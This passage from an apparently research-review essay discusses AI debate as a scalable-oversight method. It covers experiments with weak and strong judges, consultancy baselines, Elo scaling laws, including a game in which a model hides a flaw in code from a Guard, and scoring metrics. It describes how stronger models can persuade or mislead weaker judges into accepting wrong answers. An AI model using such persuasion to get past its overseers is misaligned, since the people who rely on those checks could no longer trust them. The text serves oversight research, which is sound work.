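Persuasive falsehoods therefore explain only some of the judge's errors. When the judge got a logic puzzle wrong, the debate had often given it the information it needed. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers tune models to answer questions directly and choose their tuning methods by scores on tests in that format, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. If they are right, training a judge for debate would remove some of the loss, whatever the judge's strength.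 Because the sample includes only errors, it can't show how often debate led the judge to a correct answer it would otherwise have missed.

### Other tests without hidden text

In Khan and colleagues' main experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not, and debate helped the judge a great deal. In a smaller set of tests, they gave the judge and debaters the same information and used GPT-4 for both roles on ten existing benchmarks. Debate beat the single-model baselines only on TruthfulQA. They concluded that debate does not help a judge that has the same information and ability as the debaters.

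The two experiments used models from different developers and had similar results for equal judges, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of Gemini 1.5 Pro. TruthfulQA may be the exception because its questions rely on familiar misconceptions, and a judge about to repeat one might reconsider when a debater points it out. Mistakes in arithmetic or logic may be harder to correct this way, since the judge has to redo the step to see who is right. This explanation is speculative, and one success in ten benchmarks could also be luck.

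Khan and colleagues' tests do not show how a weaker judge would have done on the same questions. A later replication on grade-school mathematics included judges that were weaker than, equal to and stronger than the debaters. It used 100 problems, each with a generated wrong answer and supporting proof, and models argued for the right and wrong answers in a single turn. The four judges ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, and the seven debaters from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

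With 100 problems, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points, so the replication could easily have missed a small benefit. It does make a large benefit for weaker judges unlikely on this kind of problem, at least with 2024 models. Judges also tended to favor debaters like themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater most often, and Llama 2 7B most often chose the larger Llama 2 13B. When the judge and a debater are from the same model family, the verdict may therefore depend partly on style.

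### Newer judges

All of these models are now several generations old. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* repeated the comparison in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters and eight other models as judges, from small open models such as Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.2. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development. The 100 pairs of statements covered ten topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The judges answered before and after each debate, so the experiment measured how much the debate changed their answers.

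The results for model judges were mixed, with no clear gain in most settings. The paper likens them to the pattern Kenton and colleagues found, in which debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. Two of its judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, fit this pattern poorly. They were almost equally accurate before the debates, but GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. If both changes are real, a judge's starting accuracy doesn't determine whether debate helps it.

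The gap between judges and debaters is also hard to measure in this experiment, because the paper ranks them by their scores on general benchmarks. These benchmarks cover many abilities but may be a poor measure of who knows more about mirror life. A judge that scores well below the debaters might still be just as good at checking a particular kind of answer. In that case, the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate would help the judge little.

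### Rating judges and debaters separately

Most of these experiments pair a few judges with one debater, so they can't separate the effect of a weak judge from that of a strong debater. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varies both. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch the other player, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. Many models play both roles against one another, and each model gets a separate rating for each role.

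The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players matters:

probability that the judge wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − J) ÷ 400))

When the judge's rating J equals the debater's rating D, the judge wins half the time. The judge wins 64% of the time when J is 100 points higher than D, 91% when J is 400 points higher, and 9% when J is 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues then ask how these ratings depend on a model's general ability, which they measure by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. They expect three stages. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play the game at all and its rating in the game stays flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises in a straight line. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows and the rating is flat again.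 In symbols:

- rating = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
- rating = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. Engels and colleagues call this curve a "double ReLU", after a neural network function that is flat up to a threshold and then rises. Where the data don't show all three stages, they use a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters to choose a simpler version. They first tested the curve on a simple counting game with a known best strategy, and all three stages appeared.

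For debate on TruthfulQA, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debater's rating changed little with its own. QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results. On BoolQ, both ratings stayed mostly flat. Engels and colleagues expected the debater's rating to stay flat because debate is adversarial. Presumably a more persuasive liar also faces a more persuasive opponent, so the two improvements roughly cancel out.

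If the debater's line really is flat, a given judge would be about as accurate with debaters far above it as with debaters slightly above it. This is encouraging for oversight, because a fixed judge would not get worse as the debaters improved. The other games that Engels and colleagues tested show that this isn't guaranteed. In one, a model called the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the code, and the Houdini's rating rose faster with general ability than the Guard's did.

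However, the model has a serious limitation for comparing weaker and equal judges. A judge's rating reflects how often it is right after a debate, but a more capable judge would also be right more often without one. Suppose debate raises a weak judge's accuracy from 55% to 65% and lowers a strong judge's from 85% to 80%. The strong judge still gets the higher rating, even though debate helped only the weak one. The rising line for judges is therefore consistent with Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate hurt their strongest judge. Chatbot Arena votes are also a rough measure of general ability, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, since people may vote for a pleasant style over a correct answer.

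Engels and colleagues also use the fitted lines to estimate how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed when each supervises a slightly stronger model. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the Guard's chances of winning at each step and find the number of steps that gives the highest product. When the final model is 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, the estimated chance of success is 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games.

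Debate comes out far ahead, but a 51.7% win rate is still low, since a judge who guesses between two answers wins half of its debates. Intermediate steps don't help much when the debaters' line is flat, because the first overseer would find the final model no harder to judge than the next one up, and every extra step would only add another chance to fail.

### A protocol that does best with weak judges

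In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which protocol did better depended on the strength of the judge. The experiment uses only hard questions on which two strong models, answering independently, disagree and one is right. In debate, each model defends its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative procedure, each model reads the other's argument, looks for the premise or step they disagree about, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

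Two weak judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with the collaborative procedure and 49.2% with debate, across two pairs of advisers and three sets of expert-level questions. One of the pairs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, also advised a stronger judge, GPT-4. With that pair, the collaborative procedure led only for judges that ranked lowest on a question set when answering alone.

Results on the SuperGPQA question set show how far the order can change. The judges' accuracies below are for the same 153 questions and the same two advisers. "Separate advice" means that the judge read each adviser's case without any exchange between the advisers.

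| Judge | Alone | Debate | Separate advice | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18.3% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 52.0% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

Debate ranked first and the collaborative procedure last when GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the order was exactly reversed with Gemma 3 4B. Debate's 3.6-point lead could be due to chance, but collaboration's 12.7-point lead is hard to explain that way.

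The collaborative score is the same for both judges because the judge rarely has to choose between competing answers. The advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed on 365 of their 367 questions, and GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer 363 times. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how often the advisers agree on the correct answer. In debate the advisers never agree, so the judge always has to choose.

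A simple calculation shows why the ranking of debate and collaboration should reverse at some point as the judge improves. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on the wrong one 37% of the time and fail to agree 3% of the time. Let q be the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two contested answers. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is q with debate and 0.60 + 0.03q with collaboration. A judge who can only guess (q = 0.5) gets 50% with debate and 61.5% with collaboration, while a good judge (q = 0.8) gets 80% with debate and 62.4% with collaboration. The two protocols tie when q is about 0.62.

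The paper proves a general version of this result, assuming that a judge with no ability picks between the two contested answers at random. In its experiments, judges sometimes did worse than random guessing. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 debated questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-4o mini as judge was right only 34.7% of the time. Weak judges can evidently be misled as well as confused, which makes debate look even worse with them than the theorem predicts.

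One reason to be careful with these results is that the ranking of judges is fragile. On GPQA, GPT-4o mini ranks below Gemma 3 4B because it answered 31 of 126 questions correctly on its own and Gemma answered 33. Two more correct answers from GPT-4o mini would have tied them. The general pattern still holds if Gemma is treated as the weaker judge throughout, since the collaborative procedure then leads by an average of 7.3 points with Gemma and 1.3 with GPT-4o mini.

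High accuracy here is also weak evidence of oversight, because the experiment assumes that the advisers are honest and follow their instructions. If both settled on the same wrong answer, a judge that accepts nearly every agreement would accept that one too. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the judges averaged 56.5% under the collaborative procedure, while Claude Sonnet 4's original answers were right 64.4% of the time on average. Trusting Claude would have been more accurate, although a judge would need some way of knowing which adviser to trust.

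Some rankings depend less on the judge. For example, Kenton and colleagues found debate ahead of assigned-role consultancy across all their tasks. But an experimenter who wants to know whether debate beats a rival protocol, or having no protocol, should report the result for each judge separately. In the collaborative experiment, the average lead of 4.3 points for the GPT-4o and Claude pair combines individual results that range from a 6.8-point lead for debate to a 15.9-point lead for collaboration.

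## How weak should the judge be, and how is it made weak?

If changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two protocols, experimenters need to choose the judge as carefully as the protocol. They have made judges weaker than debaters in four main ways: hiding a text from the judge, using a smaller or older model as the judge, stopping the judge from reasoning in writing, and giving only the debaters a tool such as a calculator. Each method weakens the judge differently, so a protocol that makes up for a missing text may not help a judge that reasons badly.

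### Hiding a text

Debate produces its largest gains in experiments that hide the text from the judge. In the QuALITY debates of Khan and colleagues, accuracy rose from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. For the model judges, debate recovered about 62% of the accuracy lost by hiding the story. Khan and colleagues picked questions that require careful reading. Fewer than half of the people given 45 seconds with the text answered them correctly.

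Khan and colleagues describe their judges as being as capable as the debaters except that they lack access to the story, so the judges mainly need to find out what it contains. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text word for word. In a further test with model judges, accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, lower when they could also argue, and lowest when they could argue but not quote.

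The human judges' mistakes also suggest that the debates worked mostly by retrieving evidence. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. An invalid inference by the judge contributed to the mistake in only 2%. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

Retrieval is still a useful function for a protocol. A supervisor with no time to read a million lines of code is much like a judge without the story, and an opponent has a reason to bring up the passage that a lone adviser would leave out. But success on this task is weak evidence that the judge could spot a bug or follow a proof. Kenton and colleagues (2024) call the restriction artificial for this reason. They expect superhuman AI to differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well as in access to information.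 The restriction is also easy to remove by letting the judge read the text.

### Using a smaller or older model

A smaller or older judge sees everything the debaters see but understands less of it. This setup is closer to the situation oversight protocols are meant for, but positive results are much harder to get. Khan and colleagues tried it with GPT-4 as the debaters and Claude 2 as the judge, on tasks such as MMLU exam questions, and found that debate did not help. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. They advised other researchers to use a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the best models available, and to create the gap by hiding information from the judge. That makes experiments easier to run, but it removes the weakness in reasoning that a supervisor of superhuman AI would probably have.

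Another problem was that debaters assigned the wrong answer on MMLU and similar tasks often conceded or admitted to the errors they had put in their own arguments. This made judging easier and raised accuracy, but the gain would disappear if the debaters lied more persistently. It happened less often on QuALITY, because a long story contains enough material to make a decent case for either answer.

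Another drawback is that a smaller model is usually worse at many things at once. Its knowledge and reasoning may be weaker, and it may lose track of long transcripts and fail to give its verdict in the required format. Elasky and colleagues tried Qwen3.5-4B as a judge of programming solutions but left out the results because the model often got stuck repeating itself. Such failures have little to do with whether a protocol gives good supervision.

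*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* ranks judges and debaters by general benchmarks, arguing that these benchmarks cover a broad range of abilities, including persuasion. They are a reasonable first filter, but an experimenter still needs to measure the gap between judge and debater on the questions in the experiment.

### Removing reasoning or adding tools

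Researchers can weaken a judge without switching to another model by turning off its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Kenton and colleagues (2026) did this in part of their training study, and also told the judge to reply in fewer than fifty words. They wanted a judge that was unlikely to solve the mathematics problems itself and would have to rely on the debate.

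Stopping the judge from reasoning in writing is an appealing way to weaken it because the judge keeps its knowledge and habits of style. But a judge uses written reasoning both to solve problems and to check what debaters tell it, so without that reasoning it may need more help and be less able to use that help. The effect also has to be measured for each model, since the judges in Kenton et al. (2024) did no better, and sometimes worse, when they reasoned in writing.

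In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) proposed tools as another source of inequality between debaters and judge, and gave a calculator to some debaters but not to the judge. A debater with a calculator could quickly find the factors of 8,051, which the judge could still confirm by hand. Tools are therefore a good way to test claims that are hard to work out but easy to check. If the judge can't check the tool's output, though, the experiment is much like one with a hidden text. A developer could also usually remove the inequality by giving the judge the calculator too.

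For questions about reasoning, a smaller or older model is probably the best choice of the four, as long as it can judge at all.

### Five pairs on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues' five pairs show how much this proviso matters. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, with solutions checked by hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. Debate beat consultancy in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 depending on the pair and the prompt. The experiment found no gain in the other two, but it could have missed an effect of up to about 3 to 5 points.

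Elasky and colleagues set two conditions for debate to help. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims. The table shows how each pair did on both conditions. Judge and critic scores are macro-F1 out of 100, and the critics' scores are calculated from their reported error rates. The last column gives the share of the judge's sampled correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, first in consultancy and then in debate.

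| Debater and judge | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge after debate | Judge checks for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 66 | 86 | 83 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 72 | 90 | 91 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 62 | 74 | 77 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 79 | 73 | 79 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 73 | 74 | 74 | 67%, 53% |

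In the first three pairs, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge, and the judge kept checking after the critic responded. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. The last column is based on ratings by another model, Claude Opus, that no person verified, so only large differences, such as the drop from 82% to 31%, deserve much weight.

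One of the programming debates shows how a critic can help the judge. The program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge ran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge wrote a test with n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected it.

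In the other debate, the proposer's program gave the wrong output when n was 0, and the critic named that case. The gpt-oss judge responded with a table of checks, in which it wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for n = 0. It accepted the program with 99% confidence.

### Checking or trusting?

A simple calculation shows why both conditions matter, and why it is hard to tell them apart. Suppose the judge alone is right on a share a of solutions, the critic is right on a share c, and their mistakes are independent. When the judge is wrong and the critic is right, the critic wins the judge over with probability s. When the judge is right and the critic is wrong, the critic misleads the judge with probability m. Then:

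change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c × s − a × (1 − c) × m

In this model, a judge that always adopts the critic's opinion has s = m = 1. The formula then reduces to c − a, so the judge's accuracy improves whenever the critic is more accurate than the judge. A judge that checks the critic's opinion perfectly has s = 1 and m = 0, so it gains (1 − a) × c, even from a critic no more accurate than itself.

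Elasky and colleagues say that both conditions are necessary. But in each of their five pairs, either both conditions were met or neither was, so the results can't show what would happen with only one. The logic puzzles were also harder than the programming problems, and only the strongest models attempted the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to separate the critic's advantage from a general difference in capability.

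Their later results suggest that judges defer more to the critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared cases in which the critic was right with cases in which it was wrong. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. They conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, with the judge mostly "rubber stamping" it. Part of the drop must come from the difficulty of the problems, since critics tend to be wrong on harder ones.

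This seems to conflict with the finding that the same judge did its own checking in 98% of the correct verdicts reviewed. Perhaps the judge checks only superficially and usually reaches the critic's conclusion. This matters for oversight because a judge that follows an honest critic can score as well as one that checks, but it offers no protection if the critic starts to lie.

### The floor and the ceiling

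The same formula shows that debate helps little when the judge is too strong or too weak. Suppose a critic is right 90% of the time and a judge 60% of the time. If the critic persuades the judge in 60% of the cases where only the critic is right, and misleads it in 20% of the cases where only the judge is right, debate adds about 20 points to the judge's accuracy. If the judge is already right 90% of the time, the gain falls to under 4 points because there are few errors left to correct. A judge that only guesses has the most errors to correct, but if it can follow just 10% of the good critiques and falls for 60% of the bad ones, it gains only 1.5 points.

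Elasky and colleagues tested a judge as strong as the model it was judging. They gave finished transcripts from Qwen3.5-122B to another copy of that model, in place of the original judge, Qwen3.5-35B. After consultancy, the stronger judge's macro-F1 was 80.5, compared with 69.2 for the weaker one. After debate, the scores were almost the same, at 83.7 for the stronger judge and 83.3 for the weaker. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 with the stronger judge. With the simpler prompt, it fell from 7.3 points to 1.9, which could be chance.

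This is some of the best evidence for testing with a weaker judge, because only the judge changed. Debate closed nearly all of the gap in accuracy between the weaker judge and the stronger one, but an experimenter who used only the equal judge would have concluded that debate hardly matters. However, the result comes from one model family and one set of problems, and the critic was much better than the weaker judge at classifying solutions.

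The floor is harder to locate. Gemma 7B was probably below it in Kenton and colleagues' (2024) experiment. Elasky and colleagues place Qwen3-4B below it too, since that judge mostly summarized arguments and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when it tried to check them. But a judge with a low solve rate can still be above the floor. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, yet debate helped it greatly, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and debate did not help it. In the logic puzzles, testing a proposed rule against a few example grids is much easier than finding the rule. The programming problems require tracing a program by hand, which is laborious, and a judge can easily produce a convincing trace that is wrong.

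### A gap on one task may vanish on another

Elasky and colleagues later added three sets of competition mathematics problems, which they judged with the two Qwen pairs and the gpt-oss pair. Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points of macro-F1 when Qwen3.5-35B was the judge, and by 6.4 points with the gpt-oss pair, which had shown no benefit on code. The researchers count the 3.4-point difference with Qwen3-4B as no effect. The gpt-oss pair can therefore look like a poor test of debate if it is tried only on code.

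The mathematics gains are smaller when debate is compared with a judge that read only the solution. Against that baseline, debate raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy by 4.9 points, made no real difference to gpt-oss-20B's and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5 points. Much of the apparent benefit for the gpt-oss judge arose because consultancy made it less accurate, with the consultant persuading it to accept wrong answers.

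In their earlier paper, Elasky and colleagues left out this kind of mathematics problem because a bad argument can still reach the correct final number. In one trial debate, the proposer reached the right number using a claim it hadn't proved, and the critic accepted it. Scored against the answer key, the critic's approval would count as correct. This weakens the mathematics results as evidence about how well arguments are checked, but less so as evidence about who gets the final answer right.

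Debaters may also have nothing useful to say, even if they are more capable than the judge in general. Khan and colleagues tried debate on the very hard science questions of GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40%. They observed informally that the GPT-4 debaters didn't know enough to build persuasive arguments.

### Saturated tasks and wrong labels

A task is saturated when models already get nearly everything right. A critic then has few wrong solutions to expose, and errors in the answer key make up a larger share of the solutions marked wrong. Suppose a proposer solves 970 of 1,000 problems, and the answer key wrongly rejects 20 of those correct solutions. Of the 50 solutions marked wrong, 40% are actually right. If the proposer had solved only 700 problems, the same 20 errors would make up about 6% of the 320 solutions marked wrong.

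Elasky and colleagues dropped several sets of logic and programming problems because their models had saturated them. Kenton and colleagues (2026) likewise avoided saturation by choosing mathematics problems of which their judge could solve about two thirds. They contrast this with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, whose model had largely saturated an easier set of problems before training began. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Weakening the debater restores some room for improvement, but a strong model held back in this way may not argue like a model at the limit of its ability.

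Wrong labels can do more damage to debate than to other protocols. Elasky and colleagues used models to audit BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found at least one flaw in 57% of them. One task required a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote sensible programs, the judge approved them, and the test counted the approval as an error.

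In Elasky and colleagues' earlier experiments on the original tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers trace this to faulty tasks and tests. A critic can also win by truthfully predicting that a good program will fail a bad test. After an audit, the researchers eventually revised 768 of the tasks and removed four.

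### Choosing the judge before the main experiment

These failures are cheap to detect in advance. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage over the judge on a small labelled sample before relying on debate. Together with the other results, this suggests a fuller procedure:

1. Audit the labels, starting with problems on which capable models agree with each other but not with the answer key.
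2. Have the debater and the judge solve the problems alone. Look for a task on which the debater has a clear lead but still makes plenty of mistakes.
3. Show the critic and the judge the same solutions, without any debate, and have each label them correct or incorrect.
4. Repeat this with several judges, including one as strong as the debaters, and with more than one prompt.
5. Give each judge some sound critiques and some false ones, and see whether its verdicts follow the truth or the critic.
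6. Set the rule for excluding judges, then run the main experiment on new problems.

The pilot should also test prompts, because changing the prompt can affect a judge's strength as much as changing the model. Removing the instructions to be skeptical raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 by about 8 points in consultancy but lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were then unreadable. The pilot debates can be short, since in Elasky and colleagues' experiments the critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit and further rounds rarely changed the verdict.

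The sample needs more than a few dozen solutions, but it doesn't have to be huge. If a critic is right 80% of the time and a judge 70%, the difference measured on 200 solutions has a standard error of roughly 4 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a 10-point lead but not a 3-point one.

An experimenter should choose judges by their abilities, not by how much debate helps them in the pilot, because keeping only the judges that improve would guarantee a favorable result. Even a fair selection limits the conclusion, since a gain among judges who can check the critic's claims doesn't show that supervisors who can't check them would also gain. The procedure also needs known answers, which the most important oversight tasks don't have. For those tasks, a developer would have to measure the gap on similar problems with known answers and hope it carries over, but the gpt-oss results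 show that the gap can change even between programming and mathematics.

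## Which baselines and scores should be used?

A judge's accuracy means little without a baseline. Debate experiments mostly use four: the judge answering alone, the judge reading the full text, assigned consultancy and open consultancy. A protocol can easily beat one of these and still lose to another.

### The judge alone and the judge with the text

A protocol that doesn't beat the judge alone is unnecessary, since a developer could train on the judge's own answers instead. Beating the judge alone shows that the stronger model has contributed something, but how impressive that is depends on how the experimenter made the judge weak. When the judge can't see the text, almost any protocol that passes on a few relevant quotations will beat this baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem and argue that it isn't limited to hidden texts. Any protocol that includes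 a stronger model gives the judge information or reasoning that it lacks by itself, and there is no obvious way to adjust for how much.

A judge with the full text is a much harder baseline to match. If debate matched it, the debaters would have conveyed about as much as the judge could have learned by reading the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) write that this would be strong evidence for debate, but debate did not match the baseline in their experiments. That result shouldn't count heavily against debate, because a supervisor who can read everything has less need of it.

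When nothing is hidden from the judge, the nearest equivalent is the stronger model's own accuracy. A judge that is less accurate than the model it judges would have done better on the test by accepting the model's answers. However, a developer can't rely on accepting answers from a model it has reason to distrust.

### Assigned consultancy

Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, as both Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out. If debate beats it, judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only one side, which is wrong on half the questions. That result was not guaranteed, since two conflicting arguments might have confused the judge more than a single argument would. But it doesn't show that debate is better than other ways of using a strong model.

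Assigned consultancy is still useful for detecting deference, because a judge who always agrees scores only 50%. In the discussion of *Open consultancy*, a researcher who worked on the earlier consultancy experiments suggested that judges may stop paying attention once a model becomes reasonably trustworthy. Developers might then have to focus supervision on likely errors, which would bring the mix of right and wrong answers back towards even. This makes the 50/50 split less artificial for supervision that targets errors.

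### Open consultancy

Roger proposed open consultancy partly as a tougher baseline. He argued that because it is simpler than debate, researchers should check that debate improves on it. He also gave cases where it could do better than debate.

Suppose an erratic judge finds the case for the right answer more convincing by 0.2 points on average, but each side's score varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge picks the side with the higher score, the debater with the right answer wins only about 56% of debates. A consultant who knows the right answer but can't predict how the judge's scores will vary does best by always arguing for the right answer, so a user who adopts the consultant's choice will always be right. To learn this strategy, the consultant must be able to pick up a small average advantage from very noisy rewards during training.

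Another case is a question that takes a long calculation with an unpredictable result. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation, because half the time the result would undermine the debater's case. A consultant with a free choice can do the calculation first and then pick a side.

A critic in the same discussion objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational, and might equally accept a proof that it's irrational, but in a debate the judge sees both and can choose only one. The example with the erratic judge assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is, which leaves out most of what debate is supposed to add. The objection seems right, but the comparison is still needed. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would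 beat debate on QuALITY if the consultant were trained with reinforcement learning, so experiments that only prompt the consultant can't settle the matter.

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline because the consultant never has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. They also ran a version with two independent consultants to check whether debate won only because it used more computation. Adding the second consultant did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems. For a developer already using RLAIF, the most relevant baseline is probably a judge that reads the solution without any advocacy, since debate would replace that procedure.

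### When the stronger model is wrong

In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues (2024), judges did not appear to be more accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy. They were more accurate in open consultancy on tasks with a text hidden from them. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. Judges also sided with the stronger model's choice at least as often in consultancy as in debate, perhaps because the consultant had no opponent.

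The protocols differ more when the results are split by whether the stronger model chose correctly. In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right, so their accuracy was high on the questions it got right and low on the others. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. This improvement has little effect on overall accuracy because the stronger model chose correctly on most questions.

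Kenton and colleagues (2024) suggest that noticing the stronger model's errors may matter most for training. A judge who agrees with a correct answer rewards one the model already tends to give, but the verdict on a wrong answer determines whether training corrects the mistake or reinforces it. A judge who accepts everything would reinforce all the answers the model already tends to give, including the wrong ones.

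The split also shows a weakness of assigned roles. Judges were about as accurate with open roles as with assigned ones when consultants defended a right answer, but less accurate with open roles when consultants defended a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the questions a strong model gets wrong being harder than average, whereas the experimenter assigns wrong answers regardless of difficulty. A model may also argue better for an answer it would have given anyway. In either case, a test with assigned roles probably understates how often a judge will miss the model's real mistakes.

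In open debate as tested, the opponent must always argue against the protagonist, even when the protagonist is right. This may explain some of the accuracy lost in those cases. Kenton and colleagues propose letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they choose the same one.

### A judge who always agrees

Suppose a strong model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. One judge accepts every answer, while another accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones.

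| | Judge who always agrees | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 900 | 765 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 135 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 82.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 (by convention) | 0.34 |

The credulous judge is more accurate but catches no errors. The other judge catches 60 errors, and 95% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 90% for the credulous judge. But it rejects 135 right answers, and each of those rejections lowers accuracy as much as a missed error does.

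This problem gets worse as models improve. To beat the credulous judge on accuracy, a judge must catch more wrong answers than it rejects right ones. With 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a judge that catches 60 errors can reject at most 59 right answers, or 6.6% of them. If the model gets 990 right, a judge that still catches 60% of errors can reject at most five right answers, or about 0.5%.

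Macro-F1 reduces this problem by scoring right and wrong answers separately and averaging the two scores. The F1 score for one kind of answer is

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts on that kind ÷ (2 × correct verdicts on that kind + all wrong verdicts)

The credulous judge scores 1,800 ÷ 1,900, or about 0.95, for right answers. It scores 0 for wrong answers because it never rejects one, so its average is 0.47. The judge that checks gives 175 wrong verdicts. It scores 1,530 ÷ 1,705 = 0.90 for right answers and 120 ÷ 295 = 0.41 for wrong ones, for an average of 0.65.

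### Guessing can change macro-F1

In an online discussion of Elasky and colleagues' results, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 can differ between two judges who are both guessing. On the 1,000 answers above, a judge who accepts each answer on a coin flip gets a macro-F1 of 0.40, while one who accepts a random 90% of them gets 0.50. If consultancy leads a judge to accept more answers and debate leads it to accept fewer, the two protocols could get different scores even if neither helped the judge tell right from wrong.

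Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating the score that guessing would get at their judges' actual acceptance rates. For the larger Qwen pair on programming problems, guessing would score 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy. This difference is about one point, while the measured difference was 14 points. So the objection is correct about the metric but explains little of this result.

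They also recalculated their results with Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A judge that guesses has a J of zero, whatever share it accepts. The credulous judge also scores zero (100% − 100%), while the judge that checks scores 0.45 (85% − 40%). By this measure, debate still beat consultancy in every pair with a reported benefit.

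Youden's J also has a simple meaning in training. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability p, and the judge gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts. If it accepts right answers at rate s and wrong ones at rate f, the model's expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (s − f)

Raising p by 0.1 increases the expected reward by 0.1 × (s − f), so J is the model's incentive to be right, which is zero with the credulous judge. J gives equal weight to accepting more right answers and rejecting more wrong ones. How the judge handles wrong answers still deserves special attention, because a weak judge can accept nearly all the right answers just by accepting most answers.

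The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth. Call the numbers of right answers accepted and rejected a and b, and the numbers of wrong answers accepted and rejected c and d. Then:

Matthews coefficient = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

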